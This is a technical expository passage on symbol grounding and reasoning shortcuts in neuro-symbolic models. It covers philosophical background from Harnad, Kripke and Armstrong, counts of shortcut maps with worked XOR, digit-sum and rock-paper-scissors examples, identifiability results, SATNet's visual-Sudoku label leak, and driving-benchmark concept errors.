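A reasoning shortcut that swaps the names of concepts resembles Putnam's argument on a small scale, because every answer stays correct after the swap. But the other terms in the rules keep their meanings, which excludes many swaps. Takemura and colleagues consider a task with handwritten digits in which a 2 and a 3 must add up to 5, and a 2 and a 4 must add up to 6. If the values of 2 and 3 are swapped, the first sum is still 5 but the second becomes 7. Putnam could save the swap by also reinterpreting addition, but a trained model cannot do that when its designer has built in the arithmetic.

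### Provisional features and fool's gold

In *Category Induction and Representation*, Harnad (1987) calls a learner's categories provisional and approximate. In *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* (1987), he notes that the things a learner must tell apart from edible mushrooms may differ between the suburbs of Tbilisi and the suburbs of Atlanta. A forager from each place might then use "edible" without error at home while relying on different features, and Harnad's account gives no reason to say that only one of them has the concept.

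This objection to the word "exactly" is reasonable, since the designers' own concepts may be provisional too. A designer who wants a network to recognise horses has probably not decided how it should classify a zebra hybrid or a bronze statue. Even so, not every concept is acceptable, because someone with a vague concept of a horse can still tell that a network is wrong when it classifies every mule as a horse.

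Harnad also considers how people could keep a name after discovering that the features they used to apply it were inadequate. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). People first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal used for trade and decoration. They then discover fool's gold, which has the features they had been relying on, and they have to look for others. Harnad goes further and supposes that every sample had been fool's gold. He thinks people could still find real gold, and that "gold" would still be the right word for what they "had been trying to pick out all along".

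The first half of the example fits Harnad's theory well, because a learner revises a filter when it fails on a new alternative. In the extreme case, people have met only fool's gold, so nothing in their samples, features or corrections would connect the word "gold" with real gold. On Kripke's account, such a word stands for the substance that nearly all the original samples share, which suggests that these people would have named fool's gold. To say that they were trying to pick out something else, we have to credit them with an intention that goes beyond anything they had sorted, and Harnad's theory does not provide one.

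Harnad says he is interested here in what people could come to know, not in what the word refers to, so he can leave this intention unexplained. The designer of a network has a more immediate problem, because the intention beyond the sorted samples is the designer's and can affect the network only through the examples, rules and corrections used in training.

### Armstrong's lost script

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, treats symbol grounding as a practical problem that learning systems must at least partly solve. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete. It is almost useless to someone who reads only English. If she also gets a short text in both Linear A and English that is enough to translate the script, she can use the whole encyclopaedia.

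The short text contains far less information than the encyclopaedia, so most of what the reader learns cannot come from the short text. She learns from it how the writer's symbols correspond to her own, and both sets of symbols were already connected to the same world. Armstrong contrasts this with a random text that has as much information, in the technical sense, as the encyclopaedia. Some key might turn the random text into true statements about the world, but the key would have to be enormous because it would have to contain all those facts.

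Armstrong's reader is like Harnad's second-language learner with the Chinese dictionary, since she already has a language whose words mean something to her. The example is a good model of the designer's position, because the designer also has meaningful words and wants to know how a network's symbols correspond to them. But because it starts from a meaningful language, it doesn't explain how symbols first get their meaning. Both the network that swaps "horse" and "mule" and the network that labels both animals "horse" fail the stricter definition, but the first is much easier to repair. A two-line key makes all its reports usable, while no key can help with the second, because its output doesn't show which animal it was shown.

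Armstrong argues that the relations among symbols are also evidence of what they mean. Suppose "gavagai" means either *rabbit* or *cooked meal*, and another word, "snark", probably means *fur*. *Rabbit* is more likely if the writer expects snark wherever there is gavagai, and *cooked meal* is more likely if the writer hardly ever expects them together. But a writer who has seen only white rabbits may use "gavagai" to mean *white rabbit*, or to mean *rabbit* while believing that all rabbits are white. The writer would behave the same way in familiar circumstances in either case, so this evidence would not show which meaning is intended.

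He also defines perfect grounding between two agents. Agent B regards one of agent A's symbols as perfectly grounded if, whatever B has observed, it assigns the same probabilities to the possible values of A's symbol as to those of a symbol of its own. Armstrong thinks this is usually far too strict. If the symbols stand for the number of people in a room, B should trust A's count when only A is in the room, and its own when only B is. He would therefore ask what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they are grounded.

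Armstrong acknowledges that this definition depends entirely on B's model of A. Suppose A has separate symbols for fear and disgust, and feels both together only when it is cold. B could treat the combination as a single symbol meaning "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly. B would then regard A's symbol for cold as well grounded, although A has no such symbol.

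## Mathematical results on when training fixes the intended concepts

Armstrong's definition of grounding depends on what one agent assumes about another. Researchers can treat grounding more exactly in neuro-symbolic models, because the designers write down the rules that derive answers from concepts. Researchers can then list every assignment of concepts that gives the right answer to every training example. If the list contains only the intended assignment, then under some further assumptions a model that learns the answers perfectly also learns the intended concepts. If it contains others, more training on the same kinds of example cannot exclude them.

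### The extractor, the rules and the map between concepts

Suppose a model receives a picture of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to compute their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The concept extractor, f, is a neural network that turns a picture x into concept values, such as (0, 1). The rule layer, β, turns concept values into a label, so β(0, 1) = 1 and β(1, 1) = 0. The model's answer to x is β(f(x)). The designer supplies β in advance, and training adjusts only f.

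Marconato and colleagues describe what the extractor has learned with a map, α, from the true concepts in an input to the values that the extractor assigns. If the extractor turns every picture of (0, 1) into (1, 0), then α(0, 1) = (1, 0). If its output varies from one picture of (0, 1) to another, α(0, 1) is the average of those outputs, which gives a probability for each combination of values. The intended extractor has the identity map, α(g) = g for every combination g of true concepts. A reasoning shortcut is any other map for which

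β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

This map depends only on the concepts in a picture, so the question becomes one about a finite list of combinations instead of a network's many weights. The map also makes two earlier worries precise. If a detector stands for *person or pattern of shadows*, as in Christiansen and Chater's example, its map merges two concepts. An exchange of names like those in Putnam's permutation argument corresponds to a map that relabels the concepts.

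### Counting the shortcuts

Some of the same researchers proved a theorem in 2023 that gives the number of shortcuts in a task. It covers maps that send each combination of true concepts to one definite combination of learned values. In words, one goes through every map the network could learn, counts those that leave all the training labels correct, and subtracts one for the intended map. In symbols:

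number of shortcuts = ∑ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in G] − 1, summed over all α in A

Here A is the set of maps the network can learn, and G is the set of concept combinations in the training data. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts the intended map, so any result above zero means the task has a shortcut.

For XOR, there are four combinations of bits. A network that reads both bits together could in principle send each of them to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. Most of these produce wrong labels:

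| True bits | Correct label | Learned values that give this label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

Each row allows two choices, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps keep every label correct, and 15 of them are shortcuts. To keep all four combinations distinct, a map must send the two matching pairs to different values and the two differing pairs to different values. Each can be done in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 maps. One is the intended map, and the other 3 are relabellings. The first relabelling swaps the two bits, the second flips both bits, and the third does both.

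The remaining 12 maps merge combinations. For example, an extractor could output (0, 0) for every matching pair and (0, 1) for every differing pair. The extractor would then compute the answer itself and use the bits only to pass that answer through the rule layer.

Now suppose the extractor has to read each bit separately. It can map a bit in only four ways: keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. An extractor that always gives the same output makes every pair match, so it answers (0, 1) wrongly. Keeping the bit is the intended map, so flipping is the only shortcut. An extractor that flips answers every question correctly while getting every bit wrong. Using a different network for each bit would not help, because both could flip.

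The XOR calculation generalises to any task in which the network can learn every map and the training data include every combination. If M combinations produce the same label, the network can map each of them to any of the M, which multiplies the total number of maps by M^M. A car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light has one combination for "go" (neither is present) and three for "stop", which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps, 26 of them shortcuts. When adding two digits from 0 to 9, ten ordered pairs add up to 9, so that sum alone multiplies the total by 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

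A count above zero shows only that correct labels are compatible with both the intended concepts and at least one alternative. It does not measure how likely a network is to learn a shortcut, because training is not a random draw from the list of maps, and a network may learn some maps much more easily than others.

### Digit sums

Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training sums. The model receives pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. One extractor separately assigns each picture a digit from 0 to 9, and the rule layer adds the two digits.

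Write α(4) for the digit that the extractor assigns to a picture of a 4. The training labels require only that

α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5.

The first equation has ten solutions, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and the second has six, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. The two equations share no unknown, so any solution of one can go with any solution of the other, and 10 × 6 = 60 maps are valid. This count leaves out the six digits that never appear in training, since the extractor could map those to any values.

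To find how many of the 60 maps keep the four digits apart, ignore the order within each sum for a moment. Five pairs of digits add up to 9, and three add up to 5:

| Pair that adds up to 5 | Pairs adding up to 9 that share a digit with it | Pairs adding up to 9 that share none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 and 9; 4 and 5 | 1 and 8; 2 and 7; 3 and 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 and 8; 4 and 5 | 0 and 9; 2 and 7; 3 and 6 |
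| 2 and 3 | 2 and 7; 3 and 6 | 0 and 9; 1 and 8; 4 and 5 |

In nine of the fifteen combinations, the two pairs have no digit in common. Each pair can appear in either order, so each combination gives four maps. Therefore 9 × 4 = 36 maps keep all four digits apart, and 6 × 4 = 24 merge some of them. One of these 60 maps is the intended one. The other 59 are shortcuts, and 35 of them keep the digits apart.

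One of the 35 reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Its sums are still right, because 4 + 5 becomes 3 + 6, which is 9, and 3 + 2 becomes 1 + 4, which is 5. One of the 24 reads 3 as 1, 4 as 5, and both 2 and 5 as 4. Its sums are also right, because 4 + 5 becomes 5 + 4 and 3 + 2 becomes 1 + 4.

Adding two training examples removes all 59 shortcuts without labelling any single picture with its digit. If two pictures of a 4 have the label 8, then α(4) + α(4) = 8, so α(4) = 4. The original sum then gives α(5) = 5. In the same way, if two pictures of a 2 have the label 4, then α(2) = 2 and α(3) = 3.

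With only the first of these additions, training fixes the concepts of 4 and 5, which all the valid maps read correctly, but leaves six ways to read 2 and 3. The task as a whole still has five shortcuts, but they would not affect a designer who needs only the 4s and 5s.

### Why ruling out swaps is not enough

In the stable-gate and driving examples, the model could exchange two names without causing an error. One test for shortcuts is to try every such exchange. In April 2026, Takemura and colleagues showed that this test is necessary but not sufficient for maps that give each concept its own name. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure as their counterexample with three numbers and helps to explain the result.

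Suppose a model receives pictures of two players' hands and has to predict the result. It classifies each hand separately. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, rock beats scissors, and two identical hands draw.

If the model exchanges "rock" and "paper", it gives the wrong label when the first player shows paper and the second shows rock. The first player wins, but the model reads the hands as rock against paper and awards the game to the second player. Exchanging any other pair also produces a wrong label, because one of the two symbols always beats the other and the exchange reverses the result.

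Now rotate all three names, so that the model reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock:

| Actual winning hand | Actual losing hand | How the model reads them | Winner under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Rock | Scissors against paper | Scissors, so the same player |
| Scissors | Paper | Rock against scissors | Rock, so the same player |
| Rock | Scissors | Paper against rock | Paper, so the same player |

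Draws are still draws, so the model gets every label right even though it misreads every hand. Rotating the names in the opposite direction has the same result. Of the six ways to give the three hands separate names, one is the intended map, two are rotations that also get every label right, and three are swaps that get some labels wrong. Giving two hands the same name also fails, because it would turn some wins into draws.

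The test is necessary because if a swap left every label correct, the swapped map would be a shortcut. It isn't sufficient because a rotation can leave every label correct even when the swaps that compose it do not. Swapping two names and then another two can produce the rotation, but the map after the first swap gives wrong answers, so a designer who checks only single swaps will miss the rotation.

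The rotations are easy to rule out once someone has noticed them. Labelling one picture as "rock" rules out both, since both assign rock the wrong meaning. Other tasks need more than one label. Takemura and colleagues describe four symbols that must each stand for a different number from 0 to 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments fit. If a label fixes the first symbol as 0, the last must be 3, but the middle two can still be 1 and 2 in either order until a second label fixes one of them.

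In general, k shortcuts and r possible concepts require at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, because each label can split the candidates into at most r groups. Here log₄ 8 = 1.5, so the two labels are the minimum. Labeling every symbol on which the valid maps disagree is always enough.

These results assume that each concept has its own name, but a trained network may merge concepts. Takemura and colleagues use a task with the digits 0 to 4 in which 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If every digit must have a different name, only the intended map satisfies these sums. If digits may share a name, the model can also read 2, 3 and 4 as either 3, 2 and 3 or 4, 1 and 2, respectively. On a larger task with odd and even digits, they counted 35 shortcuts, only one of which kept all the digits distinct. A task that passes the one-to-one test may therefore still have shortcuts that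 an ordinary network could learn.

Finding out whether a task has shortcuts can also take a lot of computation. Three yes-or-no concepts have 8 combinations of values, and there are 8⁸, or almost 17 million, maps from these combinations to each other. With four concepts, there are about 18 billion billion maps. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means that a shortcut is quick to verify once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that there are none. Programs for solving logical puzzles can still handle many realistic tasks, because they exclude large groups of maps at once.

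### The identifiability theorem

So far the maps have given one definite reading for each combination of concepts. Real extractors produce probabilities, and a network might put a probability of 0.5 on each of two readings. A count of definite maps does not obviously say anything about such mixtures. A theorem that Marconato and colleagues credit to work from 2025 closes this gap under four assumptions:

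1. The label depends on the input only through the true concepts, and the model has the correct rules.
2. Each input has exactly one combination of true concepts.
3. Each combination of concepts has exactly one correct label.
4. If two combinations have different labels, dividing the probability between them makes the model less certain of its most likely label than it would be with the better of the two alone.

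If these assumptions hold and the number of shortcuts is zero, the task is identifiable. Every model that fits the training labels as well as possible then has an extractor that agrees with the intended one on all inputs the training process could produce, except perhaps on a set with probability zero.

The fourth assumption, extremality, deals with the mixtures. Suppose an extractor splits its probability between reading two digits as 0 and 1 and reading them as 0 and 2. A probabilistic rule layer will then split its probability between the sums 1 and 2, so it gives neither with certainty. The model can give the correct label with certainty only if the extractor puts all its probability on readings that have that label. If any of that probability is on a wrong reading, an extractor that always gave that reading would also produce the correct label. It would therefore be a definite shortcut,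 and the count has already excluded those. Models that use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, satisfy the assumption only for some definitions of "and" and "or".

The theorem applies to the best possible fit to unlimited data. A model that has seen few examples, or whose training stopped too early, might have the wrong concepts even if the task is identifiable.

The second assumption is also substantial, because it requires every input to have definite correct concepts. It holds for clear pictures of digits, but it fails if the designer has not decided whether a bronze statue counts as a horse. The theorem takes the designer's intended concepts as given and establishes when training recovers them, so it cannot help decide what they should be.

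The hardest condition to meet is often that the count be zero. If the network can learn every map and two concept combinations share a label, the count is above zero because the extractor can substitute one for the other. An unrestricted network can therefore satisfy the theorem only if each label corresponds to only one combination of concepts, in which case the designer has in effect supplied the concepts along with the labels. The theorem is more useful for restricted networks, such as one that reads each digit separately, because their count can be zero even when many combinations share a label.

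### Four causes of shortcuts

The counting formula depends on the rules β, the combinations in the training data G and the maps that the network can learn A. It also requires a standard for what counts as a good fit, which comes from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to these four causes, and changing any one of them can change the count:

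| Cause | Original task | Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Say whether at least one of two bits is 1 | Report twice the first bit plus the second | 26 | 0 |
| Data coverage | Sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | Add 4 + 4 and 2 + 2 | 59 | 0 |
| Network class | XOR, reading both bits together | Read each bit separately | 15 | 1 |
| Loss | Sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | Also penalise the merging of different digits | 59 | 35 |

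In the first row, the new rule gives the four combinations of bits the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label reveals both bits. Adding a second rule to the original one can also help. For instance, if the digit model is trained on products as well as sums, the pictures of 4 and 5 have the labels 9 and 20, and those of 3 and 2 have the labels 5 and 6. This reduces the number of shortcuts from 59 to 3. The model can still exchange 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that only the intended map remains.

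In the last row, a loss could penalise merging by requiring the model to redraw each picture from the digit assigned to it. If the model assigns 4 to pictures of both 2 and 5, the 4 does not determine which one to redraw. The requirement does not penalise maps that give every digit a different wrong name, because the model can learn to draw a 2 whenever it has assigned a 4.

The causes also interact, so the same training data can determine the concepts for one network and leave them almost completely open for another. The four sums 4 + 5, 3 + 2, 4 + 4 and 2 + 2 leave no shortcuts if the extractor reads each picture separately. If it reads both pictures together, how it reads two 4s no longer limits how it reads a 4 and a 5. The four sums then have 10, 6, 9 and 5 solutions, so 10 × 6 × 9 × 5 = 2,700 maps from picture pairs to digit pairs give the correct sums.

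Christiansen and Chater argued against Harnad that a finite set of examples can never determine a concept. They are right if the learner could acquire any concept at all. If something restricts the concepts it can acquire, a few examples may be enough, as they are for the digits. But the restriction here applies to the map between true and learned concepts. It assumes that the extractor treats every picture of a 4 the same way, including pictures outside the training set, which the examples do not guarantee.

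### Renaming concepts after training

As the stable example showed, a key can repair exchanged names but not merged ones. To make a key, someone shows the trained model a few annotated pictures and records which symbol it produces for each concept. If a rock-paper-scissors model labels rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, the key maps each label back to the right concept, and every later output is correct.

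If a digit model classifies both 2 and 5 as 4, its output does not show which digit it received. Earlier layers may still contain that information, but recovering it would require training a new extractor rather than renaming the old one's concepts.

Renaming has a further limit when an input contains several concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, it works if the learned concepts match the true ones except for their order and a reversible change to each. All three relabellings for XOR meet this condition, since they only swap or flip the two bits.

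Under the driving rule, however, a map can keep every combination distinct and still mix up the individual concepts. If the values for "pedestrian" and "red light" are written in that order, (1, 0) means a pedestrian and no red light. A model could leave (0, 0) unchanged and turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), (1, 0) into (1, 1), and (1, 1) into (0, 1). It would always stop when it should. But its "pedestrian" symbol would be on only when there was a pedestrian or a red light but not both, so renaming the symbol would not make it match either concept.

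Five of the 26 shortcuts in this task keep all four combinations distinct, but only the one that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" simply renames single concepts. A key that translates whole combinations could correct the other four. Such keys quickly become impractical as concepts are added, because 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations.

Renaming matters even more for models without a rule layer, since nothing in their training refers to concepts by name. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) ask what such a model can learn from examples of many classes. In one illustration, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". The model receives pictures and the animals' names but no list of concepts.

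Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, comparing sharks with turtles separates the concepts found only in sharks from all those that turtles have. The learned values for the shark-only concepts then do not change when "shell" or "ocean" changes. But this comparison cannot separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Separating those two would require another class that has only one of them. Given enough variety among classes, the model can recover each class-related concept separately, up to the order of the concepts and a transformation of each one's values.

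A person would still have to look at the results and decide which of the learned concepts to call "shell", but renaming can remove the remaining ambiguity. The guarantee assumes that the picture determines its concepts through a smooth, reversible process, that the concepts are independent of one another within each class, and that the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. The independence assumption looks doubtful for many natural categories. Among birds, for example, size and wing shape are likely to be related.

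### How far label error limits concept error

Designers can usually measure how often a model's labels are wrong, but not how often its concepts are. A 2024 result, which Marconato and colleagues review, shows that a low error on labels does not guarantee a low error on concepts if the network can learn any map.

The result uses a measure called knowledge complexity, which is the average number of concept combinations that a label excludes, weighted by how often each label occurs. With four combinations, the maximum is 3, reached when every label excludes all but one. In XOR, each label excludes two combinations, so the value is 2. Whenever the value is below the maximum, some extractor has no error on labels but unlimited error on concepts.

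Whether the error is unlimited depends on how one measures it. The proof uses a penalty that grows without bound as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, so an extractor that assigns probability 1 to a wrong reading has an infinite penalty. If one instead counts the share of wrong readings, the error cannot exceed 100%. The XOR extractor that flips every bit reaches 100% while getting every label right. The theorem shows that a bad extractor exists but does not show that training will find it.

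A better guarantee is possible if the same extractor reads each part of the input separately. Work from 2023, also in the overview, gives a condition for this case. When every part of an input shows the same concept, such as two 4s, the label must be different for each concept. Addition satisfies this condition because doubling different digits gives different sums, but XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s both produce 0.

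If the condition holds for inputs with k parts, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error as the label error approaches zero. To see where the root comes from, suppose a model misclassifies a small share e of its 7s as 1s. When it adds two 7s, it misclassifies both in about e² of cases and outputs 2 instead of 14. The label error from these cases is much smaller than the concept error that causes it. With two parts and a label error of 1%, the bound on the concept error is a constant times 10%, the square root of 1%.

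This is probably too pessimistic for addition, where misreading only one of the digits always makes the sum wrong, but the guarantee has to cover every rule that meets the condition, including rules that hide single mistakes. Apart from smaller factors, the number of examples it requires grows as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the accepted concept error and k is the number of parts. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples with two parts and a thousand times as many with three.

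The condition on rules also requires suitable data. The training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 uses addition but still allows 59 shortcuts, because it never pairs a digit with itself. If the trainer chooses the two pictures independently, some examples will repeat a digit, and the argument applies.

A low average error across concepts could also hide frequent mistakes about one of them. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits. If all digits are equally common, 1% of examples have the label 0 and 19% have the label 9. Marconato and colleagues describe work from 2025 that predicts 9 is then easier to learn than 0, even though the label 0 reveals both digits. If the trainer makes all the labels equally common, 0 becomes easier.

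### When the model also learns the rules

All these results assume that the designer supplies correct rules. Some models learn the rule layer as well, so they can compensate for wrong concepts with wrong rules. Marconato and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for a combination of concepts and rules that gives correct labels in an unintended way.

For XOR, 16 maps fit all four examples when the correct rule is fixed. If the model also learns the rule, which can assign either label to each of the four learned combinations, there are 16 possible rules, and 168 pairs of a map and a rule fit the examples. In 24 of these pairs, the map keeps all four combinations distinct and the rule compensates for any renaming. These include the intended pair and others that differ from it only in how the bits are named. In the other 144 pairs, the map merges combinations.

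Swapping concept names does less harm in these models than in an ordinary neuro-symbolic model, because no fixed rule refers to the concepts by name. If the model reads every 0 as a 1 and learns its rule in those terms, someone can translate the concepts and the rule together. The identifiability theorem also has a counterpart here: under similar assumptions, removing all the definite joint shortcuts removes the mixed ones too. However, removing all the definite ones is harder than in an ordinary model because there are many more combinations of concepts and rules to exclude.

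Correct concepts do not guarantee correct rules either. In an example from the overview, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer for every combination in the training data (0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1), but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. If the designer wanted only the concepts "even" and "odd", the model has learned both. Annotating more digits would not correct its rule; the model would need an example of the missing combination.

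## Experiments on models that combine neural networks with rules

A model that learns its rules along with its concepts can, in theory, reach correct answers through the wrong concepts in many ways. SATNet, an early and much-praised model of this kind, had the more basic problem that it reached no correct answers at all unless it received the names of the digits it was supposed to work out for itself. Nobody noticed this at first because a flaw in the experiment supplied the names.

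### SATNet and visual Sudoku

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network layer that learns logical rules from solved examples. The layer represents a problem with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "this cell is not 5 or that cell is not 5", and searches for values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. During the search, variables can take values between true and false, so backpropagation can pass through the layer and training can adjust the clauses.

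SATNet was tested on Sudoku, in which a player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and 3-by-3 square. The layer needs 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. A conventional network that also received a map of the empty cells solved 15.1%.

In visual Sudoku, the clues are pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A classifier reads each picture and passes its result to the SATNet layer, which fills in the grid. Wang and colleagues trained the two parts together, and the combined model solved 63.2% of new puzzles. They compared this with a ceiling of 74.7%, the approximate chance of reading every clue correctly when a puzzle has the average 36.2 clues and the classifier reads 99.2% of digits correctly, as their type does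 (0.992^36.2 is about 0.75). They presented the result as end-to-end learning, in which a model learns everything from puzzles and solutions without separate training in reading digits.

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, first presented in 2020, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found that SATNet had in effect received concept supervision after all, in the form of a correct label for every clue. Training compared the whole output grid with the whole solution, including the cells that already contained clues. This is harmless when the clues are symbols, since SATNet copies them to the output and there is no error to correct. When the clues are pictures, the output for a clue cell is whatever digit the classifier read, so any misreading counts as an error that training can correct.

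Chang and colleagues then excluded the clue cells from the comparison. SATNet solved 97.6% of puzzles with symbolic clues, whether or not these cells were excluded. When the clues were pictures, it solved no puzzles in any of ten runs, and the classifier never read digits better than chance.

A reasoning shortcut produces correct labels from the wrong concepts. SATNet without the leak did not produce correct labels, so it does not fit this definition, although Marconato and colleagues count SATNet among the affected models in their overview. The experiment shows that training can fail to find any solution that produces correct labels, even one that uses the wrong concepts. It also shows how easily a model can seem to have learned on its own the concepts that its trainers accidentally taught it.

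Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test, in which a model has to read a single digit, represent it with one of ten intermediate symbols, and learn a one-to-one matching from those symbols to ten outputs. Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance, while others reached about 99% after adjustments such as making the classifier learn more slowly than the rule layer. The test cannot show whether the intermediate symbols have their intended names, because the learned matching can undo any swap of names. All 10! (about 3.6 million) ways of naming the digits work equally well, so a model that passes has achieved identification only in Harnad's sense.

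### Clustering the digits before naming them

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, tackled visual Sudoku without labels for the clues, using labels only for the cells that the model had to fill in. In principle, these labels can still determine which digit each clue shows. If a model reads every 3 as a 5, a row with a 3 among its clues and a 5 among its labeled cells will appear to have two 5s, which the rules forbid.

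Their method has three steps:

1. A generative network called InfoGAN sorts the pictures into nine groups by appearance, without labels. A smaller classifier then learns to assign pictures to these groups.
2. The SATNet layer learns to fill in grids using the group numbers. For each group, training compares the blank cells that SATNet fills with that group's number with the cells that the solution labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rewards a close match with one of them.
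3. Once the matching is clear, the researchers fix it as a key from groups to digits and train the whole model in the usual way.

The second step is possible because the rules of Sudoku would be the same if nine letters replaced the digits. SATNet can therefore start learning the rules before anyone knows which group is which digit. At the end of this step it filled in only 22.3% of cells correctly, about twice what guessing would achieve, but that was enough to match the groups to the digits.

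Topan and colleagues measured how often the models solved whole puzzles and also how often they read the clues correctly, so their results show label accuracy and concept accuracy side by side:

| Model and training labels | Puzzles solved | Cells correct | Clues read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SATNet, labels for clues and blanks | 66.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Original SATNet, labels for blanks only | 0% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
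| Clustering first, labels for blanks only | 64.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

Concept accuracy and label accuracy rise and fall together here, unlike in a shortcut, where a model gets the labels right with the wrong concepts. Misreading even one Sudoku clue usually leads to a wrong solution. When Topan and colleagues changed one clue in puzzles with symbolic input, SATNet's success rate fell from 96.6% to 3.2% if the altered puzzle still had a solution, and to zero if it did not.

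The method divides the problem much as Harnad's account and its stricter successor do. Clustering gives each class of pictures an arbitrary name, and the key connects those names to the intended ones. The key cannot separate digits that clustering has merged. Topan and colleagues found that the clusters had to be at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell short. The designer also has to know that there are nine categories and rely on the pictures grouping by digit. InfoGAN can also pick out the slant and thickness of handwriting, which would be useless for Sudoku.

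Topan and colleagues also showed that SATNet could be trained more reliably than commonly thought. Even with the leak, eight of ten runs by Chang and colleagues had failed completely, which suggested that success depended on the random starting weights. Topan and colleagues traced the failures to a bug in the backpropagation code and to the point in the network from which the program took its readings of the clues. The corrected model trained reliably, so the high failure rate had been due more to that particular program than to the difficulty of learning the concepts.

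### Pedestrians, red lights and ambulances

BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam pictures for training models to decide what a car should do. In the simplified version that Marconato and colleagues discuss, the concepts are "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model can stop and go correctly in every situation even if it swaps the two reasons for stopping or merges them into one. If it merges them, its "red light" symbol might turn on for either a pedestrian or a red light, while its "pedestrian" symbol never turns on.

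However, the models' explanations can be wrong. When a pedestrian steps onto a road with no traffic lights, either model will stop the car and give a red light as the reason. A person would notice the mistake by comparing the explanation with the picture, but not by reading only a log of the car's decisions.

The confusion becomes dangerous when another vehicle uses the same concepts under different rules. In an emergency, an ambulance may drive through a red light if there are no pedestrians on the road. If its designers reuse the car's concept extractor, the results are:

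| What is on the road in an emergency | Correct concepts | Exchanged concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The model with exchanged concepts endangers pedestrians and delays the ambulance at red lights. The merged model is worse for pedestrians because it never stops for them in an emergency.

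A formal safety check could miss this. Engineers sometimes use automated reasoning to prove that a network has a property such as never driving on when a pedestrian is present. If the proof uses the model's own "pedestrian" symbol, both faulty models can pass. The merged model passes trivially, because its symbol never turns on.

The ambulance example is a thought experiment, and nobody has reported an accident of this kind, but Marconato and colleagues do report that neuro-symbolic models trained in standard ways have learned shortcuts on driving benchmarks. They cite *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), which analyses shortcuts and possible remedies both mathematically and in experiments. It concludes that shortcuts are difficult to deal with and cast doubt on how far one can trust or interpret existing neuro-symbolic models. *Neuro-Symbolic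 Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also describes poor performance on data unlike the training data as a consequence of shortcuts.

Adding new concepts later can also spread the confusion. Marconato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of teaching the faulty car to stop at stop signs too. It might then treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, because its concept of a red light was already wrong. Marconato and colleagues also report that shortcuts have made it hard for neuro-symbolic models to learn a series of tasks.

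### Measuring concepts when the right answers are known

A benchmark can reveal shortcuts if its makers have recorded the correct concepts for each picture. Researchers withhold these during training and later compare them with the model's concepts. The choice of measure matters, as a simple calculation for the driving rule shows. Suppose the test pictures contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither, each in a quarter of cases:

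| Measure | Correct concepts | Exchanged concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-or-go accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Red light" accuracy | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| "Pedestrian" accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Concept collapse | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

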